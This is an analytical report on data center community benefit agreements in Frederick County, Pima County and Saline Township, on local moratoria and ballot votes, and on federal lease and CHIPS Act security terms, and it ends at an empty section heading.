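Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package* appeared on the day Fitzwater rejected the deal. The package looks smaller relative to the size of the campus. Catellus offered to cut its planned floor space by 3.3 million square feet, or nearly 20%, which would have left more than 13 million. The payments therefore came to about $8 per square foot, compared with $30 in St. Louis. Catellus also projected that the finished campus would bring the county $215 million a year in taxes and fees, according to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026).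 The whole package equaled about six months of that projected revenue.

The noise limit was stronger than Lancaster's because it was a fixed number. Noise at the property line could not exceed 55 decibels, while the industrial zoning allows 70. A sound 15 decibels quieter has about one-thirtieth of the energy, and people hear it as roughly a third as loud.

The water terms depended on a new system for cooling the data centers with treated wastewater. The county would design and build the system, and Catellus would reimburse the county. The campus's maximum allocation of drinking water would fall from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000 once the system was working, so any delay by the county would also delay the reduction. The system could supply up to 5.3 million gallons a day of reclaimed water, so the campus might use more water in total while taking less from the drinking supply.

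Catellus also promised to publicly support a state law allowing the county to tax data center equipment. That promise would have cost Catellus little, since the companies that own the servers would probably pay the tax, and the legislature could still refuse to pass the law.

All the duties would have passed to later owners of the land. A transfer needed the county's written approval, which the county could not unreasonably withhold. Lenders with the power to sell the property had to accept that the county's rights came before theirs, so a foreclosure should not have wiped out the developer's promises. Neither Lancaster nor El Paso has a say over who buys its site.

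### What the county would have given up

Catellus already had protection on part of the site. By 2025, 1,311 acres had preliminary subdivision approval and data centers were under construction, according to the Maryland Department of Planning. The draft would have extended the frozen rules to the rest of the property for eight years, with a possible extension of up to five more years.

The county would also have agreed not to hinder the project's applications and to pay for its own legal defense of the approvals, according to WCBM's *Frederick data center deal promises $110M. What does the developer get?* (2026).

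The draft defined "Impairing Actions" as any county zoning, regulatory or legislative action that reduced the project's density, restricted its use or otherwise undermined the developer's ability to build. Any such action would automatically have been a breach and would have paused the developer's deadlines while it lasted.

Either side would have had 60 days to cure a breach. The county would probably have found this harder than Catellus, because curing an impairing action could mean repealing a law it had just passed. The dispute would then have gone to non-binding arbitration, where a neutral person gives a decision that neither side has to accept. The other side could have sued for damages only after the arbitration. Frederick County told residents that if it broke the agreement, it might have to return money and pay penalties.

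### A new rule in year five

Suppose the county signs the agreement in 2027, and by 2032 Catellus has paid $60 million, most of which the county has spent on the school and the community center. That year, a new council responds to complaints by banning data center buildings within 1,000 feet of homes. The ban would eliminate two planned buildings that do not yet have approved site plans.

| | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
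|---|---|---|
| Buildings with approved site plans | probably protected | protected |
| The two later buildings | the new rule applies | the 2027 rules apply |
| Developer's deadlines under the agreement | none | suspended while the county enforces the rule |
| County's risk if it enforces the rule | an ordinary zoning lawsuit | damages for breach, and possibly repaying money it has spent |

The council would probably exempt the campus from a setback rule. But the county allows new data centers only in a zone around the campus, so a rule with that exemption would protect very few people.

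The county's best argument for enforcing the rule would be the exception for health, safety and welfare. The draft would let the county restrict the property under that exception only for reasons it applied county-wide. Catellus could argue that a rule about data centers is not county-wide if the county allows them in only one area. The county could answer that the state statute contains no such limit and that a contract cannot narrow the exception. Even if the county won that argument, it could still face a claim for damages unless the same exception covered impairing actions.

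Something similar has already happened on the Blentlinger land, where by 2023 a new owner was seeking approval for 610 homes. The county expected the homes to add 378 students, and the area's schools failed its capacity test at every level. The county attorney advised that the 2014 code still applied because of the agreement. That code let a developer go ahead despite a failed test by paying a school construction fee, as long as no school was above 120% of its capacity. The court opinion in *In the Matter of Cleanwater Linganore, Inc., et al* (Kehoe, 2025) records that planning commissioner Carol Sepe expected overcrowding but did not oppose the project, because the agreement "ties our hand."

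The county had kept some flexibility in that contract, which froze the option of paying the fee but not the amount. Challengers objected that another of its 2014 agreements, which was broader, froze county rules on subjects from stormwater and environmental protection to architecture, according to the law firm Gordon Feinblatt's *Relating to Real Estate*. The county later changed its rules on buffers around bodies of water, but the courts upheld the freeze, according to Midpage's *Cleanwater Linganore, Inc. v. Frederick*.

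### The blocked referendum and the rejected deal

The dispute over the campus began with the county's data center zone. In 2025 Fitzwater and the county council decided to limit data centers to the Eastalco area, and in December the council created the zone, which covers about 2,600 acres. The zone closed other industrial land to data centers but gave the campus nearly 1,000 more acres, including wetlands and streams, according to the environmental group Nature Forward's *Quantum Frederick, Frederick County, MD*. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Frederick County will limit new data center development* reports that more than 21,000 residents signed a petition against the zone.

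Opponents wanted voters to decide in November 2026 whether to keep the zone. Around the end of June, the Maryland Supreme Court blocked the referendum. The Federation reports that the court ruled that zoning ordinances are not subject to referendums and that the ballot question was unclear in any case. Fitzwater then paused new data center applications until December 31 while the state finished a study of the industry's effects, according to MeriTalk (2026).

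The ruling made the proposed freeze more important. Residents could not repeal the zone themselves, but they could still elect officials who would shrink it. The agreement would have stopped those officials from applying a smaller zone to the campus, except for health, safety or welfare reasons. According to WCBM's summary of Baltimore Sun reporting, critics said the deal could limit the authority of future county leaders. Residents had only ten days to comment on the draft.

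Fitzwater replied that the agreement reduced the impact of development the county had already approved, and that officials had sought "as much investment as we could out of the land developer." The county added that it could hold more comment periods and that a future council could still shrink the zone on other land. Fitzwater's argument is strong for the 1,311 acres where Catellus already had approvals, but weaker for the rest of the property, where the county still had a choice.

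The draft also arrived two months before an election. Frederick has Maryland's only large-scale data center development, according to *How data centers came to dominate politics in Maryland's purplest county* (Willis, 2026). Observers told WTOP News that anger over proposed data centers had already helped remove local politicians in some Maryland counties in the June primaries (*Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries*, 2026).

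Fitzwater rejected the agreement after hearing residents' concerns and extended the pause on applications to July 1, 2027 (Gibson, 2026, *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer*). Fitzwater won re-election in November. Louisa Conklin, who had spoken at a rally outside one of the county's data center open houses, won a council seat (Gibson, 2026, *Frederick County Voters Decide Local Leadership as Maryland Election Results Take Shape*).

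No revised agreement was publicly known by early December 2026. The parties never signed the draft, so there is no new contract for them to amend or for opponents to challenge. A 2021 development agreement, which the draft would have amended, still covers the campus.

Catellus can keep building where it has approvals, without accepting the lower noise limit, cutting floor space or paying the $111 million. The county kept its power to rezone the rest of the property, but only the county executive can propose a new map of the zone, and Fitzwater supported the current one. So the county may have turned down $111 million to keep a power it will not use. But Catellus cannot submit new applications while the pause lasts, which gives it a reason to return with a better offer.

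## How much bargaining power host communities have

Host communities get most of their bargaining power from approvals that developers need. Frederick County, for example, could turn down $111 million because Catellus still needed its permission to build on the rest of the site. Developers' bargaining power comes mostly from being able to build elsewhere.

Suppose a site is worth $200 million more to a developer than its next-best site, and the host community would accept the noise, traffic and lost farmland for $50 million. Any payment between $50 million and $200 million leaves both sides better off than no deal. Where the payment falls in that range depends on what each side knows about the other and which side loses less from delay. If the next-best site is only $30 million worse, the developer will build there rather than pay $50 million.

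A host community's bargaining power changes as the project advances. A developer that has only an option to buy the land loses little money by leaving, but it loses more once it has paid for things it can't move elsewhere. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that bargaining power then shifts from multinational companies to the governments that host them. Permits shift power back to the developer, because a developer with vested rights no longer needs the community's consent. A host community is therefore strongest when the developer has committed a lot of money but still needs an approval.

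A developer's threat to leave also works only on people who want the project, as Miklian (2026) points out in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*. Officials may fear losing the tax revenue, but residents who want no data center at all get what they want if the developer leaves.

### Restrictions and construction in 2,191 projects

Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, compiled a list of 2,191 American data center projects and compared it with records of local restrictions, such as moratoria, which pause new applications for a set time. Between January 2017 and October 2026, local governments in 445 of the country's 3,222 counties adopted 603 restrictions, 534 of them in 2026. Of the 445 counties, 256 had no recorded project, so governments there were setting terms before any developer had publicly announced one.

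Where a project came before any restriction, local governments usually acted quickly or not at all. Thirty-three counties saw their first restriction within six months of their first announced project, nine in the following six months, and twelve in the year after that.

Miklian compared construction starts among 898 projects with a known announcement month and county. In counties with a restriction within six months of the announcement, 18 of 110 projects (16%) had started construction by October 2026, compared with 370 of the other 788 (47%).

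That gap of 31 percentage points is misleading because most of the projects facing early restrictions were new. Developers announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, so these had at most ten months to break ground. If no project ever started that fast, only the other 24 could have started, or 22% of the total, even if the restrictions had no effect. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank to 7.9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16.8 points fewer construction starts to 2.0 points more, so early restrictions may prevent a good deal of construction or none.

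The study also matches projects and restrictions by county, although many restrictions cover only a single city or township. Some exempt the project that provoked them. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications but let a data center by the AI cloud company Nebius continue through review, and Birmingham, Alabama, did the same for two projects already in permitting. Of the 24 canceled projects in the group of 110, only eight were canceled after the restriction, while ten were canceled before it and six in the same month.

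Miklian expected the largest effect where residents had organized before the vote, but found the reverse. In counties with earlier recorded opposition, 17 of 71 projects had started, compared with one of 39 in counties with none on record. Miklian suggests that residents often organize only after a developer files for a permit, when a moratorium on new applications is too late. This is plausible and fits the idea that communities lose power as developers obtain permits. But counties with little recorded opposition may also have less news coverage, so some construction there could be missing from the records.

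Miklian concludes that communities are more likely to succeed if they act within six months. There is good evidence that they tend to act in that period, but much weaker evidence that doing so stops projects. The study also measures only whether projects start or stop, so it can't show whether a moratorium leads to better terms from a developer that stays.

### The ballot questions of November 2026

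On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 places across eight states decided 42 questions about data centers. By Miklian's count, the side opposed to data centers won all 42. Voters approved all 26 binding bans, moratoria and conditions on developers. They rejected all six binding measures that would have helped a project, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. The other ten questions were advisory.

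In local ballot votes on data centers, the side favoring restrictions won 60% to 88% of the vote, with a median of 77%. Every question that explicitly asked voters to support a data center failed. Most of these places had voted Republican in the 2024 presidential election. They probably aren't typical American towns, since a question is more likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry.

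Local votes can strengthen a city's bargaining position or end bargaining altogether. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters backed a rule requiring the city to get voter approval before offering tax incentives to a data center developer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The rule helps the city's negotiators because they can truthfully tell a developer that voters will reject a weak deal. Monterey Park, California, banned data centers in June 2026 with 86% of the vote, which leaves nothing to negotiate.

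Local governments usually adopt moratoria to gain time. In nearly all of the 14 that the Federation reviewed, the stated reason was that the zoning code did not yet cover data centers. Local officials it interviewed advised others to decide whether, where and on what conditions they would accept a data center before starting talks with a developer.

Opposition is stopping more projects without slowing the industry as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported that cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and that there were more than 20 in the first three months of 2026. In May 2026, the rating agency Moody's raised its 2026 capital spending forecast for six large American cloud and AI companies to $785 billion.

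### Tucson's refusal and Pima County's agreement

Beale Infrastructure planned up to ten data center buildings on 290 acres southeast of Tucson, Arizona, under the code name Project Blue. The first phase would cost $3.6 billion. The land belonged to Pima County, and under the plan Tucson would annex it and supply reclaimed water for cooling. In a presentation to residents, Beale Infrastructure (2025) offered to spend more than $100 million to bring reclaimed water to that side of the city, including a pipeline of about 18 miles.

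Local officials had been discussing the Tucson project since 2023. According to Industrial Info Resources (2025), nondisclosure agreements hid the intended tenant, Amazon Web Services, from the public and most city officials. New Project Media's *ZONING* reports that the city council voted unanimously to drop the project on August 6, 2025, after months of protest, and that Tucson lost a $100 million water investment as a result.

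The vote did not stop Project Blue. In June the county had rezoned the land and agreed to sell it for $20.8 million, and the sale could go ahead without annexation. Beale switched from water cooling to air cooling. A source told the Arizona Daily Star that Amazon then withdrew because "they can't live with air cooling." The Star also reported that Beale was negotiating with Meta instead. KGUN 9's *Amazon Web Services no longer attached to Project Blue* reports that county supervisor Matt Heinz confirmed Amazon had left and said the city's decision had played a part.

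Tucson's control of the water gave it considerable bargaining power. Its refusal to supply the project forced a redesign that uses far less water and contributed to the developer losing its tenant. But Tucson had no other control over the site, and the developer's best alternative to a deal with the city was to pursue the project on the same land under a different government.

The county then had to seek its own terms. Scott (2025) explained in *Chair Scott's Statement Regarding Binding Memorandum of Agreement Houghton Data Center Project* that officials had expected Tucson to secure some of them in the city's development agreement. By December, the county had little left to trade because it had given up its two best bargaining chips, the rezoning and the land, six months earlier.

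The community gained no bargaining power from the power supply either. State regulators approved the project's electricity contract four to one on December 3, and one commissioner noted that the utility, Tucson Electric Power, has to serve every customer in its territory, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission (2025).

Beale made its promises to the county in a November letter, and officials objected that they were unenforceable, AZ Luminaria (2025) reported. On December 16 the supervisors voted three to two for a memorandum of agreement. It requires a closed-loop, air-cooled system, so the site should need water only for uses such as bathrooms and kitchens. Beale also pledged $15 million for education and other local programs, and "commercially reasonable efforts" to match all its electricity use with renewable energy, according to AZ Luminaria (2025). But under the Federation's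 reading of the contract, the developer alone decides what to pay.

The county gave up the right to specific performance and to several kinds of damages. The renewable energy promise is even harder to enforce. If Beale matched only 40% of its electricity use with renewable energy, an independent verifier would presumably report the shortfall. The two sides would then have to meet and, if that failed, go to nonbinding mediation. They could not take the dispute to court.

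Scott called the document binding and enforceable. Supervisor Andrés Cano, who voted against it, called it a "press release with an exit door." Cano's description fits the energy and money promises well. The water terms are more secure, mostly because Beale has designed the project around air cooling and has no city water supply as an alternative.

The utility got much firmer terms than the county did for the same site. Its contract requires the customer to make minimum payments, provide credit security and pay a fee if it terminates, according to Tucson Electric Power's *Data Center Campus Proposal*. The utility could not simply turn the customer away, but it controlled the terms of the electricity service the project needed, and state regulators had to approve the contract. The county asked for its promises after it had agreed to sell the land.

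That electricity contract covers only the first of three phases, so the developer will need state regulators' approval twice more. The county will have no vote either time. The county approved the agreement without knowing which company would use the data center. Cano thought county administrators should have insisted on finding out.

### Saline Township's lawsuit and settlement

Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan, also refused a data center. Related Digital, an arm of the real estate firm Related Companies, wanted the township to rezone 575 acres of farmland. The board voted four to one against the rezoning on September 10, 2025. Two days later, the landowners and a company affiliated with Related sued.

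Michigan bars local governments from completely excluding a lawful land use for which there is a demonstrated need. Saline Township was vulnerable to a claim under that rule because it had no industrial land. Its lawyers warned that the developer might also demand damages, and mentioned a $50 million judgment against another Michigan township in a zoning dispute. Saline's insurance covered only $500,000, including legal fees, according to The Sun Times News. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, also feared that the developer might partner with a public university. Universities are exempt from local zoning, so the township could have ended up with a data center that it could not tax or control.

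A long lawsuit would also have been expensive for the developer, Related, but the company could absorb a loss, while the township might have had to raise taxes to pay for one. On October 1, the board agreed to settle after changing some of the developer's terms, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*.

On October 15 the court entered a consent judgment, a settlement that has the force of a court order. It limits noise to 55 decibels at the property line and bans evaporative cooling and expansion of the campus. According to Sheldon's *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward*, the developer must post a $2 million bond for roads, pipes and landscaping, and set up a fund of $5 million to $10 million to eventually dismantle the site. The developer also can't sell or lease the property to tax-exempt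 organizations, which should address Lucas's worry about a university.

Sheldon's figures for the cash payments add up to $12 million, while those in Planet Detroit (2025) add up to $14 million. Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils." Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the township should have asked for much more or refused to settle, because the sum was "probably a joke for them."

| | Pima County | Saline Township |
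|---|---|---|
| Form of the deal | memorandum of agreement | consent judgment |
| Cash | $15 million, at the developer's discretion | $12 million to $14 million |
| Noise limit | none | 55 decibels at the property line |
| Money set aside in advance | none mentioned | completion bond and dismantling fund |
| Main remedy | limited damages, and only mediation on renewable energy | an order from the court that approved the deal |

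The township failed to keep the data center out, but it got stronger terms than Pima County, which had welcomed one. One reason is that the developer needed the township's signature to end the lawsuit quickly, while Beale already had a contract for its land. The township's terms are also stronger because they are in a court order, which it can go back to court to enforce if the campus is too loud.

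Residents can't easily do the same. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives nearby, tried to intervene and have the settlement voided. The judge ruled in early 2026 that the case was closed and her request came too late, Planet Detroit reported. At that hearing, a lawyer for the developer argued against delay, saying the company had already paid the electric utility a nonrefundable $40 million and had $2 billion of equipment on order. Money already spent makes it harder for a developer to walk away, as Vernon expected, but the developer can also cite that spending in court as a reason to let the work continue.

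The settlement names RD Michigan Property Owner I as the developer. The campus is for Oracle, whose customer OpenAI will use it as part of Stargate. Neither Oracle nor OpenAI is responsible to the township for the noise limit or the dismantling fund unless it took on those duties separately.

### A second negotiation in Saline

The township had more bargaining power nine months later. The settlement required it to approve a 12-year, 50% tax abatement. By July 2026 Oracle wanted the abatement calculated on a project value of $43 billion, which would have saved $147 million a year, Gardner reports. The township replied that the project was worth $4.8 billion when the two sides settled, and approved the abatement on that basis. This reduced the savings to less than $20 million a year.

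If those yearly figures held for all 12 years, the smaller abatement would preserve more than $1.5 billion for the local governments that share the tax, over a hundred times the cash in the settlement. The real amount will be lower because computers lose value quickly. The board also added a clawback that lets local governments demand repayment if, for example, the developer does not finish promised site improvements, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026).

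The developer still needed an approval, and by then it had far more to lose. It had broken ground in June, with about 700 union workers due on the site, according to Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*. Abandoning the campus over a smaller tax break would have made no sense. WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026) reported that Oracle was still promoting the project in late September.

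Even then, the township had limited bargaining power. Supervisor Tom Hammond told residents that refusing the abatement altogether would violate the settlement. At just under $20 million a year, the abatement would still save the companies well over $200 million over twelve years, many times what they paid in cash.

### What a month of delay costs

*Local Governments are Learning How to Negotiate With Data Center Developers* (Jordan and Stoll, 2025) argues that communities have more bargaining power than they realize, because developers are racing to bring computers online. The cost of the Saline campus gives a rough idea of how much a delay can hurt a developer.

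The campus is designed for 1.4 gigawatts and costs $43 billion, or about $31 billion per gigawatt. If investors and lenders expect 8% a year on their money, a finished one-gigawatt site that stands idle costs about $205 million a month:

*$30.7 billion × 8% ÷ 12 = $205 million*

This figure leaves out lost profit and the aging of the site's chips, so leaving a finished site idle actually costs more. The table shows how many days of delay, at that rate, would cost as much as each of several benefit packages.

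| Package | Amount | Equivalent delay at an idle one-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Saline Township | up to $14 million | 2 days |
| Pima County | $15 million | 2 days |
| Lancaster | $20 million | 3 days |
| Festus | $45 million | 7 days |
| Frederick County (rejected) | $111 million | 16 days |

The comparison overstates communities' bargaining power, because they usually negotiate long before the developer has spent $31 billion. In Saline in early 2026, only $2 billion had been committed, so a month's delay would have cost about $13 million at the same 8%, close to the whole cash settlement. A year's delay from litigation would have cost around $160 million, so Related could have paid the township several times the settlement and still saved money.

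A developer that can pay more doesn't necessarily have to. Delay also doesn't hurt a developer that is already waiting for something else, so a six-month moratorium may not matter if the grid connection won't be ready for 18 months. Much of the $31 billion goes on servers, which a company can send to another site if one campus is late. The buildings, the power equipment and the place in line for electricity are harder to move.

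A community also has to be able to cause the delay and withstand the consequences. Saline could have delayed the project by fighting in court, but it risked a judgment far larger than it could pay. A state fund to cover small towns' legal costs in such cases could have strengthened Saline's position more than advice on drafting contracts.

### Secrecy, state law and rival sites

Officials who don't know the tenant can't judge how urgently it needs the site or how much it might pay. Secrecy also keeps communities uninformed during the early months, when they are most likely to act. Miklian found local news coverage of projects by the month they were first recorded in 60% of counties with at least three local news outlets, but in only 40% of other counties. Where reporters gave the date of an upcoming hearing or vote, residents typically had 12 days' notice.

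Secrecy can backfire on developers, though. Jordan and Stoll report that proposals in Tucson and Indianapolis broke down after the public learned of nondisclosure agreements. In Waterloo, Iowa, residents pressed for a moratorium after they discovered the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

A state can take away all local power to restrict data centers. West Virginia forbids counties and municipalities from limiting them "in any way," according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. A county there can still ask for benefits, but the developer can refuse and build anyway. Other states have shortened permit deadlines or narrowed the grounds for refusing an application. New York instead imposed a statewide moratorium in July 2026. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws, but its proposal appears to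 leave state laws on data centers in place.

Developers can also look for a friendlier county. In Box Elder County, Utah, commissioners voted unanimously in the spring of 2026 to advance a 40,000-acre data center project despite protests. About 86% of American counties have no recorded restriction on data centers, but many of those lack the power lines or fiber-optic cables a large campus needs, so far fewer can compete for one.

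The number of places open to developers may also be shrinking. Miklian studied counties that shared an opposition group with a neighbor that had just adopted its first restriction. Over the next three months, these counties adopted their own restriction in five of 54 monthly observations, compared with about one in 900 nationwide. After adjustments, the increase can't be distinguished from zero. If restrictions do spread this way, the places that remain open will gain bargaining power, because a developer with few alternatives should be willing to pay more.

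On-site power strengthens a developer's position when it is choosing a site, because it can consider places with a weak grid and doesn't have to wait for the local utility. Doña Ana County's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes Project Jupiter, a campus on about 1,400 acres in New Mexico with its own power plant and batteries. Once a developer has built a power plant beside its data center, however, it has even more money tied to that location, which should help the county if the developer later needs approval to expand.

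### Gifts, pledges and promises without a contract

Companies facing opposition increasingly offer gifts. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Oracle and others gave $10 million for a recreation center in the city of Saline that will have a waterfall and a lazy river. Compass Datacenters paid $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint has proposed paying every household $10,000 if it can build a large data center for Amazon. Some residents have called the offer a bribe.

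A gift needs no enforcement once the money arrives, and a household might well prefer $10,000 to a share in a community fund. But the company chooses the amount, the timing and the recipient. The recreation center is in the city of Saline, not in the township that hosts the data center.

Some companies have also begun to give up tax breaks. Microsoft pledged in January 2026 not to seek local property tax reductions for its data centers. A town that collects the full tax loses one remedy, because it has no tax relief to cut or claw back if the company breaks its other promises. El Paso's penalty for job shortfalls, for example, works only because Meta gets tax relief there.

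A town that still has something the developer needs can ask for other remedies, such as the liquidated damages in St. Louis or the letter of credit in Lancaster. A pledge alone gives a town neither, and a company can abandon its pledge when its finances or management change.

In Memphis, Tennessee, the mayor proposed setting aside part of the tax revenue from a data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The money would go to residents of Boxtown, a neighborhood that Jordan and Stoll describe as bearing the brunt of the project. This would be a city budget decision that places no duty on xAI, so Boxtown would have no contract to enforce against the company if the city later spent the money elsewhere.

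Henrico County, Virginia, also relied on its own tax revenue, but it had already collected the money, so it did not need a promise from any developer. It put $60 million from data centers into a housing fund that should support 750 homes over five years.

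## Federal precedents for security and safety terms in site leases and subsidies

The local agreements described so far cover noise, water, jobs and money, and almost none restrict what happens on the computers. The federal government has tried to go further, using site leases for AI data centers and subsidies for chip factories to set security terms that no general law imposed.

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for "frontier" AI data centers, meaning ones that could train a model about as good as the best in existence. Companies would own the buildings and pay market rent.

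### What the 2025 order required of companies

*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) lists ten terms for the leases. The departments could omit a term if they lacked the authority to require it or thought it would harm national security or the public interest.

One term required companies to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security to protect everything developed, used or stored at the site. This included model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The Commerce Department would choose the standards through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute, after consulting the Departments of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.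 Read literally, the term would also have covered a model trained at the site and later copied to a private data center.

Another term required the owner or operator to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of models at the site that would assess national-security and other significant risks. The order did not require tests before a model's release, set a standard that models had to pass, or give the institute power to stop a release. A company could therefore have cooperated fully and still released a model it had learned was dangerous without breaching this term.

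Companies also had to report who was financing the data center and the models running in it, and exclude any investor the departments rejected on national security grounds. They had to take part in regular government assessments of models developed at the site and, where appropriate, offer those models to the government for national security work at market rates or better.

The order let one company own the data center and another operate it, but its duties applied to companies that had contracted with the government, not to an AI company that was only a tenant. If a developer had signed the lease and rented the computers to an AI company, the developer would have promised cooperation on models it did not control. It would have needed to pass that duty on to the AI company in its own lease, as Lancaster's developers would have to do with CoreWeave on noise.

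The electricity term was much stricter than Lancaster's. Lessees had to obtain enough new clean generation, from plants that could deliver power to the site, to match the data center's use hour by hour. A wind farm's surplus at night could not offset gas power used the next afternoon. Nuclear power counted, as did fossil fuel plants that permanently captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

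The departments would consider bidders' plans for prevailing wages, apprentices and union agreements when choosing a winner, but the ten lease terms did not include labor standards. Whether the winner's plan became binding would have depended on what the departments put in the lease.

The Defense Department had a year to write regulations protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. The Energy Department was to impose substantively the same rules on its own land, as far as the law allowed. The order set no penalty for refusing to cooperate on evaluations, though a lease could have added one. It sensibly assigned model evaluations to the AI Safety Institute while a different department held the lease, whereas at Atlantic Yards one agency had both to promote the project and to penalize its developer. But the institute could not end a lease, so it would have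 needed that department's help against a company that stopped cooperating.

### The revocation and the later federal sites

President Donald Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, after 190 days. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to the order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements." The clean-power term fits the climate part of that description, but none of the ten lease terms concerned diversity. The objection did not mention the terms on model security and evaluations, which ended because they were in the same order.

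No company had signed an Energy Department lease under the order by then. The department was supposed to choose winning bidders by the end of June 2025, but in April it was still collecting information about 16 possible sites. It chose four of them on July 24, the day after the revocation, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025). It invited the first bids in September, for land at Idaho National Laboratory, and followed that autumn with requests for Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky.

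The table compares the order's terms with published accounts of those solicitations and of two projects chosen in July 2026.

| Subject | Executive Order 14141 | Later federal sites |
|---|---|---|
| Model security | follow federal standards that protect model weights | no such standard described |
| Model evaluation | sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | none described |
| Foreign involvement | report investors and exclude those the government rejects | majority American ownership and a foreign-influence review at Savannah River |
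| Electricity | new clean power, matched hour by hour | new generation, with gas allowed |
| Costs | lessee pays, including for decommissioning | much the same |
| Labor | considered when choosing a winner | not among the main criteria described |

The government kept the terms that protect it as a landowner. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a law firm's comparison of the four solicitations, reports that the government offers the land "as is, where is" and that the companies must build, operate and eventually decommission everything. At Savannah River, lessees must also provide a decommissioning bond, which Lancaster did not get. Sweetspot's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land*, a procurement website's summary, says leases there can run for up to 50 years.

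Some security terms also remain at Savannah River, but they mostly protect the site and keep out foreign owners. Visitors need badges, for example, but workers at the companies' own facilities do not need security clearances. The ownership restrictions do not prevent hackers from stealing a model from a data center.

In Idaho, the Energy Department offered little besides land. It refused to share its electricity network, water rights or fiber-optic cables, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. It also offered no funding and wanted rent mainly in cash (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*). Bidders could propose giving the department computing power, so a lease might secure some public access to the machines. The order would have gone further by requiring companies to plan how startups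 and small firms could buy spare computing capacity.

In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency in charge of the Savannah River bidding, chose the contractor Amentum for a one-gigawatt data center. The data center would run on natural gas at first and nuclear power later. The selection began negotiations but was not a final lease award (NNSA 2026), so negotiators could still add security terms to the lease.

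Nine days later the department announced a campus at Paducah that would cost more than $100 billion. Brookfield will develop the data centers, and NextEra plans two gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The announcement does not mention carbon capture, which the gas plants would have needed to pass the 2025 order's clean-power test. It forecasts 600 permanent jobs, or one for every $167 million invested. It covers electricity prices at length but does not mention model security or testing.

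Federal sites can also weaken a host community's bargaining position. Local zoning generally does not apply to public infrastructure on federal land, so a county may have no permit to trade for benefits. The 2025 order told agencies to look for land near communities that wanted AI data centers. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes the current program as partly a way to "overcome growing local opposition." States keep some control. At Paducah, for example, Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power agreement.

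### The CHIPS Act's limits on chipmakers

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidize semiconductor factories in the United States. Congress attached two security conditions to the awards to keep recipients from also expanding advanced chipmaking in China.

The first restriction bars the recipient, for ten years from the date of the award, from materially expanding its chip production in a "country of concern," a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Commerce Department's 2023 rule defined a material expansion as building a new plant, or adding physical space that raises an existing plant's capacity by more than 5%. For older types of chip, a company can expand an existing plant by up to 10%, or build a new one if at least 85% of its output serves the local market.

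The second condition bars recipients from knowingly conducting joint research or licensing technology with a "foreign entity of concern" if the technology raises national security concerns. This rule covers knowledge rather than factories, so it is closer to what a limit on sharing AI models would look like. It is also harder to monitor, because a research partnership does not require a construction site.

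A company that breaks either condition can lose its whole award. The rule on joint research allows "recovery of up to the full amount of Federal financial assistance." The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* quotes this wording as a strong example for other programs. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, for example, won up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona factories and also has plants in China. If it broke the ten-year limit there, it could have to return everything it had received.

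The company must notify Commerce before making a significant transaction that would expand its production in a country of concern. Commerce consults the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence and has 90 days to decide whether the plan would break the agreement. If it would, the company has 45 days to prove that it has abandoned the plan. If it does not, Commerce must recover the money, although it can instead agree to measures that reduce the security risk. Companies must also keep records and hand them over on request.

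Advance notice suits this kind of promise because a transfer of technology can't be reversed. Repayment afterward would punish the company without removing the harm, whereas if a town discovers that a data center created 40 too few jobs, the company can still hire 40 people. The system depends on honest reporting, but a new chip factory takes years to build and is hard to hide, and federal intelligence agencies can look for one.

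The act's other conditions were often weaker. The law barred companies from spending the subsidy on share buybacks, but a company could use the subsidy for a factory and its own money for buybacks. The AI Now Institute points to BAE Systems, which received one of the first awards, $35 million, during a multibillion-dollar buyback program. Commerce had encouraged companies to refrain from buybacks but had not required it.

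### How Intel's clawback changed

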